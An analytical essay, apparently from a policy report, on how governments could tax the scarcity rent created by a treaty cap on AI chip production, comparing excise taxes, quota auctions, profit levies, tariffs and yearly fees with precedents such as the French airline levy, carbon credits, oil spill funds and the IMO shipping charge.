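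Nvidia's prices provide an indirect check on the elasticity of demand. A seller that is free to choose its output makes the most profit when its margin, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity of demand for its product. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8 per cent would imply an elasticity of about 1.3 for its own chips. The elasticity for all AI chips should be lower, because Nvidia's figure includes customers who would switch to a rival. The check is rough because Nvidia's suppliers are short of capacity, so it may not be free to choose its output.

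On this evidence, the elasticity seems most likely to be between 0.5 and 1 for the first year or two of a cap and higher after that, but I would not plan a budget around either estimate.

An elasticity of 1 or less could also lead a dominant chip maker to leave part of its quota unused. A company with no rivals would take in at least as much money from fewer chips, so it would want to make fewer. Today, a dominant company that cut production would risk losing customers to other chip makers, but under a cap, rivals that had used up their quotas couldn't serve those customers. A tax on each chip would make cutting production more tempting, and the tax would then raise less than estimated.

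### Profits that exist without a cap

At its current gross margin, Nvidia spends about $25 of every $100 it receives on the direct cost of its products and keeps the other $75 as gross profit, even without a cap. If e is 1, a 30 per cent cut raises the price of a $100 chip to $143. The gap between price and cost is then $118, but only $43 of that is new rent.

Research, design and administration take only a small part of Nvidia's gross profit. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the company had operating expenses of $5.8 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion, and its gross margin was 73.4 per cent (NVIDIA 2025). A year later, revenue had doubled and the margin had hardly changed. The company expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

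Nvidia's suppliers have gained more from the current shortage. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5 to 66.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. SK hynix's operating margin, the share of revenue left after production, research and administration costs, rose much more, from 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 80 per cent a year later, according to SK hynix (2026). SK hynix (2025) had called the earlier quarter its best ever.

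Those memory profits are effectively scarcity rent, though no treaty created them. The average price of SK hynix's DRAM, the type of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, rose by a percentage in the high twenties in a single quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company says demand for high-bandwidth memory is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). It expects shortages to last through 2030. A cap set at the number of chips the available memory could support would therefore not raise prices.

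In their latest quarters, Nvidia made a gross profit of about $87 billion and TSMC one of about $31 billion, while SK hynix made an operating profit of about $62 billion. The total is about $180 billion in three months. Some of it comes from phones, personal computers and other products, but existing profits are still much larger than the new rent in most of the estimates.

Like the single seller in the earlier example, Nvidia would lose profit on chips it could no longer sell. At its current margin, a 30 per cent cut would cost it about $97 billion a year in gross profit. Before any levy, Nvidia would lose $38 billion a year overall with e at 2, after counting the $59 billion of added rent, but would gain $32 billion with e at 1. A levy that took all of the added rent would leave it $97 billion worse off in either case.

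### What a government could actually collect

Governments already tax the profits of chip makers, so part of the rent would reach them without a levy. NVIDIA said in late 2025 that it expected a tax rate of 17 per cent. TSMC's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, summarised in The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026), imply a rate of about 16 per cent. If companies could deduct the levy from taxable profit, a $100 levy would reduce their corporate tax by about $17, so governments together would gain about $83.

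They might not share that gain fairly. An international fund could receive the full $100 while the producer's home country lost the $17. The loss would matter to a country that has come to rely on chip makers' taxes. South Korea, for example, expects at least 500 trillion won in tax revenue next year, up from an earlier estimate of 412 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

#### Contracts signed before the cap

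A buyer with a fixed-price contract would receive chips for less than their new market value and keep the scarcity rent. A government could charge the seller the full levy anyway, but the money would come out of the seller's pre-cap profit margin. Exempting these sales would avoid that but reduce revenue until the contracts ran out.

There is no published figure for how many AI chips Nvidia has sold in advance at fixed prices, but memory contracts suggest that the share could be large. SK hynix has agreements of up to five years with 14 major customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). SK hynix says the agreements reflect market conditions, so some may guarantee volume but let the price change. In that case, suppliers could still claim part of the rent.

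Nvidia has also committed to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, including $203 billion in the financial year ending in January 2028. If a cap left Nvidia unable to use 30 per cent of that year's orders, it would still owe about $61 billion for them, unless the contracts excused it from paying. This expense would not reduce the rent on the chips Nvidia sold, but the company would probably ask to subtract it from the levy.

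#### Hidden production and smuggling

Undeclared chips reduce revenue because nobody pays the levy on them and because they lower the price of declared chips. If hidden output equalled 5 per cent of the cap and the elasticity e were 1, the market price would be 36 per cent above its old level instead of 43 per cent. The rent on legal chips would fall by 16 per cent, from $129 billion to $109 billion. At the other two elasticities, the loss would be 15 and 18 per cent.

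The American tax on CFCs is a rough guide to whether losses on this scale are realistic. Boroshok puts the tax lost to smuggling at $100 million a year, about 14 per cent of what the government would have collected in 1994 had there been no smuggling. There are far fewer AI chip factories than there were sources of CFCs for smugglers, which should make hidden production harder, but each chip is worth much more.

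#### Substitutes and more efficient software

Buyers who cannot afford new AI chips may run smaller models on ordinary graphics processors, repair old hardware or rent computing power in countries outside the cap. As these options improve, the elasticity of demand rises. An increase from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the gross rent from $314 billion to $129 billion, even if the cap stayed the same.

More efficient software can have the opposite effect. Suppose programmers double the work each chip can do, which halves the cost of that work. If e is 2, customers want four times as much work and therefore twice as many chips at the old price. The cap becomes much tighter, and the gross rent rises from $59 billion to $208 billion. If e is 1, customers want twice as much work, which takes the same number of chips, so the rent doesn't change. If e is 0.5, they want only 41 per cent more work and need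 29 per cent fewer chips. The cap then barely binds, and the rent falls from $314 billion to $6 billion.

So the revenue in the highest initial estimate is also the most likely to disappear. That risk matters because AI services have been getting cheaper very quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, with models that matched or surpassed it for $0.10 by early 2026. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition explain some of these price declines, so the declines overstate the gains from software.

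Chip sales have nonetheless kept growing, which suggests that demand is more elastic in the long run than the short-run estimates indicate. But buyers have also moved to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, while the price of any given level of quality fell sharply. A cap that included limits on AI research, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, might slow both efficiency gains and the release of better models for buyers to move to.

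The table below applies these deductions to a 30 per cent cut from sales of $430 billion a year. It assumes that hidden chips equal 5 per cent of the cap, that the government exempts half of first-year sales because of old contracts, and that the levy reduces corporate tax revenue by 17 per cent of what it raises. For the later year, it assumes that those contracts have ended and each chip does twice as much work, with demand otherwise unchanged. For both years, it assumes that the levy takes all of the rent on taxed chips and that companies use their full quotas.

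| $ billion a year, except price | e = 2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after the cap (100 before) | 120 | 143 | 204 |
| Gross rent in the first year | 59 | 129 | 314 |
| After hidden production | 50 | 109 | 256 |
| After exempting half of sales | 25 | 54 | 128 |
| Capturable rent in the first year, after lost corporate tax | 21 | 45 | 106 |
| Gross rent in the later year | 208 | 129 | 6 |
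| Capturable rent in the later year | 162 | 90 | near 0 |

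## Ways to collect the rent and who has the power to do it

A government can collect the scarcity rent by taxing each chip as it leaves the factory, selling the right to make chips, or taxing chipmakers' profits. It can also charge for chips at the border, or charge their operators an annual fee. These methods differ in how much of the rent they take, how companies avoid them, and which government receives the money.

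| Method | What the government measures | Who pays, and when | What it misses | How companies avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excise tax | Chips or computing power | The maker, at packaging or first sale | Gains on older chips; much of a dominant seller's profit | Re-rating chips, hiding output, building stocks early |
| Quota auction | Rights to produce | The winning bidder, before production | Nearly everything, if one company has no rival bidders | Bidding rings, production outside the quota |
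| Profit levy | Profit above a set level | Each company in the supply chain, after the year ends | Profit that companies report abroad | Shifting profit, overstating costs |
| Tariff or export charge | Chips crossing a border | The importer or exporter, at customs | Chips that stay where they were made | Rerouting, undervaluing, renting chips abroad |
| Yearly fee | Chips in data centres | The operator, every year | Chips at small or secret sites | Splitting up or hiding clusters |

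### A tax on chips or on computing power

AI chips are probably easiest to count at the packaging plants that join processor and memory, because few plants can do this. But most of these plants are in Taiwan, so Taiwan's government would collect the tax. The United States could instead tax the designer's first sale, as it did with CFC makers, but it would have to rely on Nvidia's records of sales that are often made abroad.

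The law would also have to define an AI chip, and companies would design chips to fall just outside the definition. Nvidia did something similar with the H20, which it designed to comply with the Biden administration's export restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*.

If the cap limits computing power, a flat tax's bias towards powerful chips also reduces revenue. Suppose a small chip provides one unit of computing power and costs $20,000 to make, while a large one provides two units and costs $36,000. The cap allows 8 million units a year, and buyers pay $40,000 per unit. A tax of $20,000 per chip leaves no profit on the small chip but $24,000 on the large one, so makers switch to large chips. They then make only 4 million chips, and the government collects $80 billion instead of the $160 billion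 it would have collected on 8 million small chips. A tax of $20,000 per unit raises the full $160 billion whichever chip they make. The large chip still earns a $4,000 profit, but only because it costs $4,000 less to make than two small ones.

If the cap instead limits the number of chips, each chip uses the same share of the cap however powerful it is, and a flat tax per chip makes more sense. So the tax should use the same unit as the cap.

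Computing power is harder to measure than the number of chips. A chip's speed depends on how precise its arithmetic is, so a company could design for whichever type of calculation the tax formula undercounts. It could also switch off part of a chip, register the lower speed, and switch that part back on with a software update after the sale. Basing the tax on the highest speed the circuits can physically reach could reduce such under-reporting. A formula that ignored memory would still favour chips with modest processors and a lot of fast memory, which are useful for running AI models.

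A government could also set the tax as a percentage of the price. In the original example, a tax of half the sale price takes $20,000 from a $40,000 chip, the same as the fixed tax. If demand strengthens and the price rises to $50,000, the percentage tax takes $25,000 per chip and raises $200 billion in total, compared with $160 billion from the fixed tax. If demand weakens, output falls to 7 million chips under either tax. But a percentage tax gives companies a reason to understate the price, for example by selling the chip cheaply and charging more for the software that comes with it.

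### Auctioning quotas

With an auction, the government doesn't have to guess the right tax rate. If many companies can make AI chips, each will bid up to the $20,000 it expects to earn from a quota. The government also receives the money before production starts.

An auction could raise almost nothing from a single seller, because nobody else could use the quotas. Letting cloud companies buy quotas and then order chips wouldn't solve this. In the single-seller example with a cap of 4 million, buyers will pay $60,000 in total for a chip and the right to have it made. The seller can charge the full $60,000 for the chip, which leaves the quota worth nothing. A minimum price of $20,000 per quota would raise $80 billion, but it would work the same way as the per-chip tax.

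Rivals such as AMD would bid against Nvidia, but Nvidia might buy quotas it didn't need just to keep those quotas from them. Governments could limit how many quotas one company may hold and cancel any it doesn't use.

States would have to agree on who issues the quotas before holding an auction. If each state received quotas for the factories on its territory, Taiwan would collect most of the money, even though an American company designs most of the chips. A joint auction would avoid this, but every producing state would have to give up control over its factories' output.

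### A levy on profits

A profit levy, unlike a per-chip tax, gives a dominant seller no reason to cut output, but the government has to decide which profits come from the cap. It could exempt each company's average profit in the years before the cap. However, Nvidia has grown so fast that this average would be far below what the company would have earned without the cap.

Companies can also move profits abroad. Suppose an American designer sells a chip for $40,000 that costs $20,000 to make, and the United States takes half the profit, or $10,000. If the designer transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, the subsidiary can charge the designer a licence fee of $15,000 a chip. The American profit then falls to $5,000 and the levy to $2,500. Tax authorities can insist that the fee match what an unrelated company would charge, but nobody sells licences to the leading AI chip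 design, so they have little to compare the fee with.

A profit levy also collects nothing when the rent goes to a company that makes a loss. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. If one of them had a contract to buy chips at the pre-cap price, it would gain from the cap and still owe nothing.

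### Charges at the border

Governments can introduce a tariff quickly because customs officers already inspect and value imports. For an excluded state, a tariff may be the only way to collect any of the rent on new chips before they reach a data centre. As the two-country example showed, a country that imposes a tariff alone mostly diverts chips to other countries. But if every buyer's government charged the same rate, the rent would go to those governments instead of the producers' governments.

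An export charge favours the producing state, which can tax foreign customers while sparing its own. The treaty would therefore have to settle whether chips are taxed where they are made or where they are used, so that the two taxes together don't exceed the rent.

Border charges are also easy to avoid, because a company can install chips in a country without a tariff and use them over the internet.

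### A yearly fee on installed chips

Governments could also charge data centre operators an annual fee for every chip they run. If the fee is $5,000 and a chip lasts four years, the operator pays $20,000 over the chip's life, ignoring interest. An operator that values the chip at $40,000 will therefore pay the maker only $20,000 for it, so the fee still comes out of the maker's rent.

Unlike a tax on new chips, the fee also applies to chips bought before the cap, which removes the incentive to stock up beforehand. Even $1,000 a year on the 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in use would raise about $20 billion annually. But the fee collects revenue from new chips slowly. In the first year, a $5,000 fee on 8 million new chips would raise $40 billion, compared with $160 billion from the excise tax.

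Governments can only charge the fee on chips they can find. The draft by Scher and colleagues would help, because it requires operators to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. Someone with 1,000 such chips could stay within that limit by spreading them over 63 sites, but they would then be much less useful for training large models, which requires fast connections between chips. The fee should depend on a chip's computing power, because a flat fee would push owners to scrap slower chips early.

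The fee would go to the country hosting the data centre, which might be an excluded state such as the United Arab Emirates. Countries competing for data centres would be tempted to lower the fee, so the treaty would need to set a minimum.

An excise tax at packaging, combined with a yearly fee on chips made before the cap, looks most practical because only a few companies would owe the tax, and inspectors would need to count chips and find clusters anyway to enforce the cap. Governments could add a profit levy to capture more of Nvidia's profit.

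### What American law allows

No existing international body has the power to tax chip makers. A treaty could require states to collect the money and pass it on, but each government would still need authority under its own law. The United States faced this problem in 1989, when its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to collect the windfall from capped CFC production.

The EPA worried that companies earning high profits from their free quotas would delay safer substitutes, so it considered charging a fee or auctioning the quotas. The government's 1990 budget included about $400 million in expected revenue from such charges. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, examined whether the EPA could impose these charges without a new law and reported its findings in testimony titled *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal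 Issues* (Hembra, 1989).

American agencies may charge for services they provide to particular companies. But several courts have ruled that such a fee could not exceed the agency's costs, and issuing a quota costs far less than the quota may be worth. Courts also allow fees that serve a regulatory purpose, provided Congress has given the agency enough authority. The Clean Air Act gave the EPA broad powers to protect the ozone layer but didn't mention fees. A court might also have asked whether the real purpose of a fee was to raise money, since the free quotas already limited production.

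The legal basis for an auction was even less certain. The government often auctioned things it owned, such as timber and oil leases, but the audit office knew of no ruling on auctioning a private company's right to keep making a product. If a court cancelled the auction, it would also cast doubt on the quotas, and the United States might then fail to comply with the Montreal Protocol. A separate fee would carry less of this risk, because the quotas could survive if a court cancelled the fee.

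Hembra expected lawsuits over the charges, although he did not conclude that they were illegal. He advised Congress to authorise the charges expressly if it wanted them, and added that it could reserve some of the money for research into substitutes. Congress instead passed the excise tax on CFCs.

His testimony also suggests that Congress need not set a chip tax years in advance, as it did with the CFC tax. In April 1989, the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may let an agency set a charge, even one that amounts to a tax, if the law gives clear guidelines. Congress could therefore let an agency adjust a chip tax each year as prices change.

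A tax without a secure legal basis could be very costly to undo. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorise most of President Trump's broadest tariffs. The government had collected $166 billion, and by the end of July it had refunded about $100 billion, including interest, according to The Business Times' *US refunds US$100 billion in tariffs struck down by Supreme Court*. If a government had already sent revenue from an unlawful chip tax to other countries, it would probably have to pay the refunds from its own budget.

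### The American charge on chip sales to China

The United States already charges for permission to sell certain AI chips to China. In August 2025, Trump reportedly agreed with Nvidia and AMD that they would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Later that month, Nvidia said the government expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). It also warned that any such request could lead to lawsuits. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from its H20 chips under the resulting licences, so 15 per cent would have been about $9 million.

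In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Trump originally asked for half of Nvidia's profits on these sales. The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* reports Meeks as saying that Nvidia's top lawyer told the committee in December 2026 he had warned there was no legal way simply to hand over profits. This is a political opponent's account of a closed hearing.

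In January 2026, the government imposed an import tariff instead. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers must enter the United States for testing, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before going on to China. Chips for American data centres are exempt. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* concludes that this effectively turns an import tariff into a levy on exports. Techzine's *US introduces AI chip tariffs and skims revenue from Nvidia and AMD* cites industry sources who said the government chose a tariff because it would be easier to defend in court than direct payments.

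The tariff relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. As Hembra explains, the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under this law in 1976. In 1980, however, a lower court rejected a fee intended to raise the price of all petrol, because the law does not allow general controls on domestic goods. A president acting alone could therefore probably tax imported AI chips under Section 232, but not those made in the United States. This gap will grow as TSMC builds factories in Arizona. It is also debatable whether a tariff that taxes only imported chips that later leave the country protects it from imports.

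The charge has probably raised little so far. In July an American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them shipped at roughly $31,000 each, the price given earlier for an H100, a 25 per cent tariff would raise about $7 billion.

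China had its own reasons to limit imports, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese processors. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of these must stay outside mainland China.

Sales then increased briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

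No official figure for the tariff revenue appears to be public. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, but the actual amount could be lower if customs officers valued the chips below their sale price, or higher if the chips in Hong Kong had already incurred the tariff. The case shows that a buyer's government can cut off the revenue by refusing the chips, especially if it has domestic alternatives.

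### American proposals to tax AI

Ramzanali lists 34 taxes on AI that American local, state or federal governments could consider, a few of which would reach chip makers or their customers. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill published by Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026, would go much further by making large AI companies pay a tax in shares.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Likely effect on the scarcity rent |
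|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment tax | Data centre operators | Takes some of it, but makers could sell more chips abroad |
| AI chip tariff or export fee | Importers and exporters | Takes some of it, but misses chips that don't cross the border |
| Token tax, on the use of AI models | AI companies and business users | Reduces it, by lowering what AI companies can pay for chips |
| Windfall profits tax | AI companies and business users | Takes some of it only if the tax covers chip makers |
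| Tax in shares | AI companies with over $200 million in yearly AI receipts | Gives the government a claim on half of it, along with half of other profits |

The bill's definition of an AI business includes making semiconductors for AI data centres, so it seems to cover Nvidia. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the US Treasury, which would then own half of it. The government would not have to separate scarcity rent from other profits. Moving profits to a foreign subsidiary would not reduce the Treasury's share of them, because the company's shareholders own the subsidiary too. But the United States would struggle to make foreign suppliers such as TSMC or SK Hynix issue shares. The bill would also take half the value Nvidia had built up before any cap, which would give the company a strong reason to oppose it.

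Under a binding cap, a tax on AI chips or computing power doesn't raise prices any further if it stays within the scarcity rent. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that taxes on computing power would raise costs and slow the adoption of AI, particularly by small firms, and so hold back productivity. This is a serious objection to a tax without a cap, but under a binding cap it applies to the cap itself.

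ITIF also warns that data centres would move abroad, and points to growing investment in Brazil and Mexico. This is a good argument against a fee or tariff in one country, but a weaker one against a tax at the packaging plant, which applies wherever the chip ends up. However, chip makers might eventually build plants in countries outside the treaty.

ITIF's other two arguments are that mass unemployment is extremely unlikely and that, by its calculation, workers' share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Even if both are right, they weaken only the case for taxing AI to replace lost taxes on wages, not the case for taxing it to compensate states for a cap.

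None of these American proposals would share the money with other countries. Ramzanali's taxes would fund local, state or federal budgets. The Senate bill would spend up to 5 per cent of its fund's value each year on direct payments to Americans and on services such as healthcare, education and housing. Congress would have to separately approve any payments to foreign governments, and voters who had been promised a dividend might not want to share it.

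## What happened to earlier levies for international purposes

Governments rarely collect taxes to give to other countries. A planned charge on greenhouse gases from ships would have raised billions of dollars a year for an international fund, but states have argued over it since April 2025 and it has raised nothing. Three older levies, on airline passengers, carbon credits and oil importers, have worked on a much smaller scale.

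| | Airline ticket levy | Share of carbon credits | Oil spill contributions | Shipping charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Passengers leaving a participating country | Credits for emission cuts in developing countries | Oil that large importers receive by sea | Ships' emissions above a target |
| Rate | €1 to €40 a ticket in France in 2006 | 2 per cent of credits | Set each year to cover claims | $100 or $380 a tonne |
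| Collector | National governments, through airlines | The UN board that issued the credits | The compensation funds, which bill importers | A new international fund |
| Recipient | Unitaid and other aid programmes | Adaptation Fund | Victims of tanker spills | Cleaner ships and developing countries |
| Yearly yield (rounded) | Up to €210 million reserved for aid in France | About $190 million in total by 2012, little since | Varies with claims, often tens of millions of pounds | $11–12 billion expected |
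| Who could refuse | Any state | States outside the Kyoto Protocol | Any state, by not joining | A third of the parties, or states with half the world's tonnage |
| Result | Still running, mostly on French money | Yield collapsed with the carbon price | Still running, without the United States | Not adopted |

### Airline tickets

France introduced a levy on airline tickets in July 2006. Passengers paid €1 for an economy flight within Europe and up to €40 for a long flight in business or first class. Airlines collected the money and passed it to the French government. That September, France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and the United Kingdom launched Unitaid, an organisation that helps poorer countries get cheaper treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

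No treaty required any country to tax airline tickets. Chile, South Korea and several African countries taxed them, while Britain contributed from its ordinary budget. Most countries did neither, and France has provided more than half of Unitaid's money. A government acting alone can tax flights without losing much revenue, because few passengers will travel to another country to save a few euros. It would lose far more if it were the only one taxing chip purchases, as the two-country example showed.

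The French parliament could also change where the money went. It capped the amount reserved for development aid at €210 million a year and kept anything above that for the national budget. Unitaid received only part of the reserved money, about €85 million a year from 2020 to 2022. In March 2025 France raised the levy sharply, to €40 for an economy ticket on a long flight, but did so to reduce its own deficit.

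### Carbon credits

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, companies in rich countries could pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. A UN board issued a credit for each tonne of emissions cut. It kept 2 per cent of the credits, which the World Bank sold to finance the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change. No government had to vote each year to provide this money, because the board took its share before anyone else received the credits.

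The levy's weakness was its dependence on the price of carbon credits, which fell from more than €10 in early 2011 to well under €1 by the end of 2012 as supply outgrew demand. The Adaptation Fund has since relied mainly on donations from governments, though it was meant to need them less than other funds did.

An international body that issued chip quotas could also keep a share to sell. In the competitive example with a cap of 8 million chips, a 2 per cent share would be 160,000 quotas, which would sell for $3.2 billion at $20,000 each. The revenue would rise and fall with the scarcity rent without anyone changing a tax rate. But if the cap stopped binding, the quotas would become worthless, as the carbon credits nearly did. They would also be worth little if one dominant company was the only serious bidder.

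### Oil spills

When a tanker spill causes more damage than the shipowner's insurance covers, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay the difference, up to a limit. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Governments report how much each company received, and the funds bill the companies directly, so the money never enters a national budget where a finance ministry could keep it.

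Member states meet every year to decide how much the funds need, so the levy has no fixed rate. In an invented example, claims come to £30 million and companies have received 1.5 billion tonnes of oil. Each company then owes 2 pence a tonne, so one that received 10 million tonnes pays £200,000.

About 120 states belong to the main fund, but not the United States, which pays for spills from a national fund financed by its own oil tax. Some member states fail to report their companies' imports, so the funds cannot bill those companies.

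Oil companies have tolerated this arrangement for decades, probably because the charge is tiny compared with the price of oil and pays for damage their own trade causes. Coastal governments also know they might need the money one day. A chip levy could be thousands of dollars per chip, and most of it would go to states the chip maker had not harmed.

### How the shipping charge would work

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a plan called the Net-Zero Framework. It would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85 per cent of the industry's emissions. According to IMO, shipowners would report each ship's fuel intensity every year. Fuel intensity is the greenhouse gas released per megajoule of energy, including gas released in making the fuel.

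Each ship would have an easier target and a stricter one, and both would tighten over time. Under the rules described in *An overview of the discussions from IMO's 83rd Marine Environment Protection Committee* (Smith, Frosch and colleagues, 2025), the owner of a ship that beat the stricter target would earn credits to sell or to save for up to two years. If the ship met only the easier target, the owner would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions above the stricter one. If it missed both, the owner would also have to pay $380 for each tonne above the easier target or cover those tonnes with credits from cleaner ships.

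Suppose the targets are 90 and 80 grams per megajoule, and a ship's fuel emits 95. The ship uses 400 million megajoules a year, roughly the energy in 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The owner pays $380 a tonne on the 2,000 tonnes of emissions above the 90-gram target and $100 a tonne on the 4,000 tonnes between the two targets. The total is $1.16 million, or about $31 for each of the 38,000 tonnes the ship emits.

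At first, many owners would probably pay the charge instead of changing fuel. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) gives October prices in Singapore of $22.78 per gigajoule for ordinary fuel oil and $48.47 for sustainable methanol. The ship in the example would spend $9.1 million a year on fuel oil. If methanol emitted 10 grams per megajoule, the owner would need it for about 18 per cent of the ship's energy to meet the stricter target. That would cost an extra $1.8 million. Paying the charge is cheaper, at least before counting any reward for using clean fuel.

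Smith and colleagues expected the charge to raise $11–12 billion a year in its first three years. The money would go to a new IMO Net-Zero Fund, which would reward ships using very clean fuels, pay for research, training and infrastructure in developing countries, and help vulnerable states pay for the transition. Governments would enforce the rules on ships flying their flag and could inspect foreign ships in their ports. A state could opt out, but ships serving its ports would still fall under the rules when they called elsewhere.

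### From approval to adjournment

The IMO usually decides by consensus, but in April 2025 Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the framework. The IMO's environment committee approved it by 63 states to 16. Approval needed only a simple majority. Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and considered the framework a compromise.

Adoption would be harder. It required two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to MARPOL's air pollution annex, which has 108 parties. After adoption, the amendment would fail if, within a set period of at least ten months, objections came from a third of the parties or from parties whose combined merchant fleets made up half of the world's tonnage. The tonnage threshold gives unusual weight to countries such as Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships.

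The Trump administration tried to stop the framework before the IMO's adoption vote, planned for October. In August, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025) rejected the framework as a global carbon tax. As the vote approached, the administration listed possible penalties for states that supported the framework. According to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*, these included sanctions on individual officials, visa restrictions on ships' crews, extra port fees and blocking ships from certain countries.

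Many delegations stopped saying how they would vote. On 17 October, states voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Schuler (2025) reports in *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called the vote. Delegates from many developing countries described the American pressure as bullying.

The threats seem to have mattered, but they can't explain the whole result. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) names Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia among the opponents, and all four had their own reasons. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping industries, threatened to break with the rest of the European Union. Some supporters may also have preferred a delay to outright defeat. If the 49 states that voted against adjourning had voted for adoption and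 the other 57 had voted against it, the framework would have fallen 22 votes short of two-thirds.

### The talks of 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. The committee refused at its spring session and set up more talks. The text had been ready for a yes-or-no vote, but states could now propose changes to it, according to National Law Review (2026).

The fund became one of the main disputes. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that opponents continued to resist it in September, even after supporters offered changes and a new name. Japan suggested letting shipowners choose where their contributions go, but other states firmly rejected this. Observers nevertheless thought that at least two-thirds of states favoured central pricing and collection.

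By late November that majority had not produced an agreed text. According to a UCL summary quoted in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), most of the states that spoke still supported a central fund, but more of them had begun to accept direct contributions to projects as an alternative.

The committee's next session opened in London on 30 November. Delegates agreed on the first day not to hold the adoption vote on 4 December, and kept negotiating instead. They ended the week without a deal. *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says they postponed the choice between the charge and an alternative until 2027.

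Delegates at the UN shipping talks approved a weaker text as a basis for further negotiation. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), a single target, at a level yet to be agreed, would initially replace the two in the earlier text. Shipowners could also invest in projects that cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. These investments could earn a return, so an owner might profit from missing the target. One delegate warned that owners would choose profitable projects and that small island states would benefit last.

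Talks will resume in April. Any substantial change to the legal text must circulate for six months before adoption. The amendment then needs at least sixteen months to take effect, and ships would not have to comply before 2030.

### What opponents objected to

The American government objected to any mandatory global price on carbon. It said the framework would raise shipping costs by about 10 per cent, push shipowners towards fuels that were expensive or unavailable, and hurt consumers. In the worked example, the charge adds 13 per cent to the fuel bill. Fuel is only part of the cost of shipping, so the 10 per cent estimate looks high for the early years, though it becomes more plausible as the targets tighten. The government proposed voluntary rewards instead, and the eligible fuels would include liquefied natural gas.

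Oil-producing states said they wanted a consensus and no punitive measures. They also argued that the timetable did not account for how little clean fuel was available. That argument is hard to dismiss, because low-carbon fuels make up less than 1 per cent of what ships burn.

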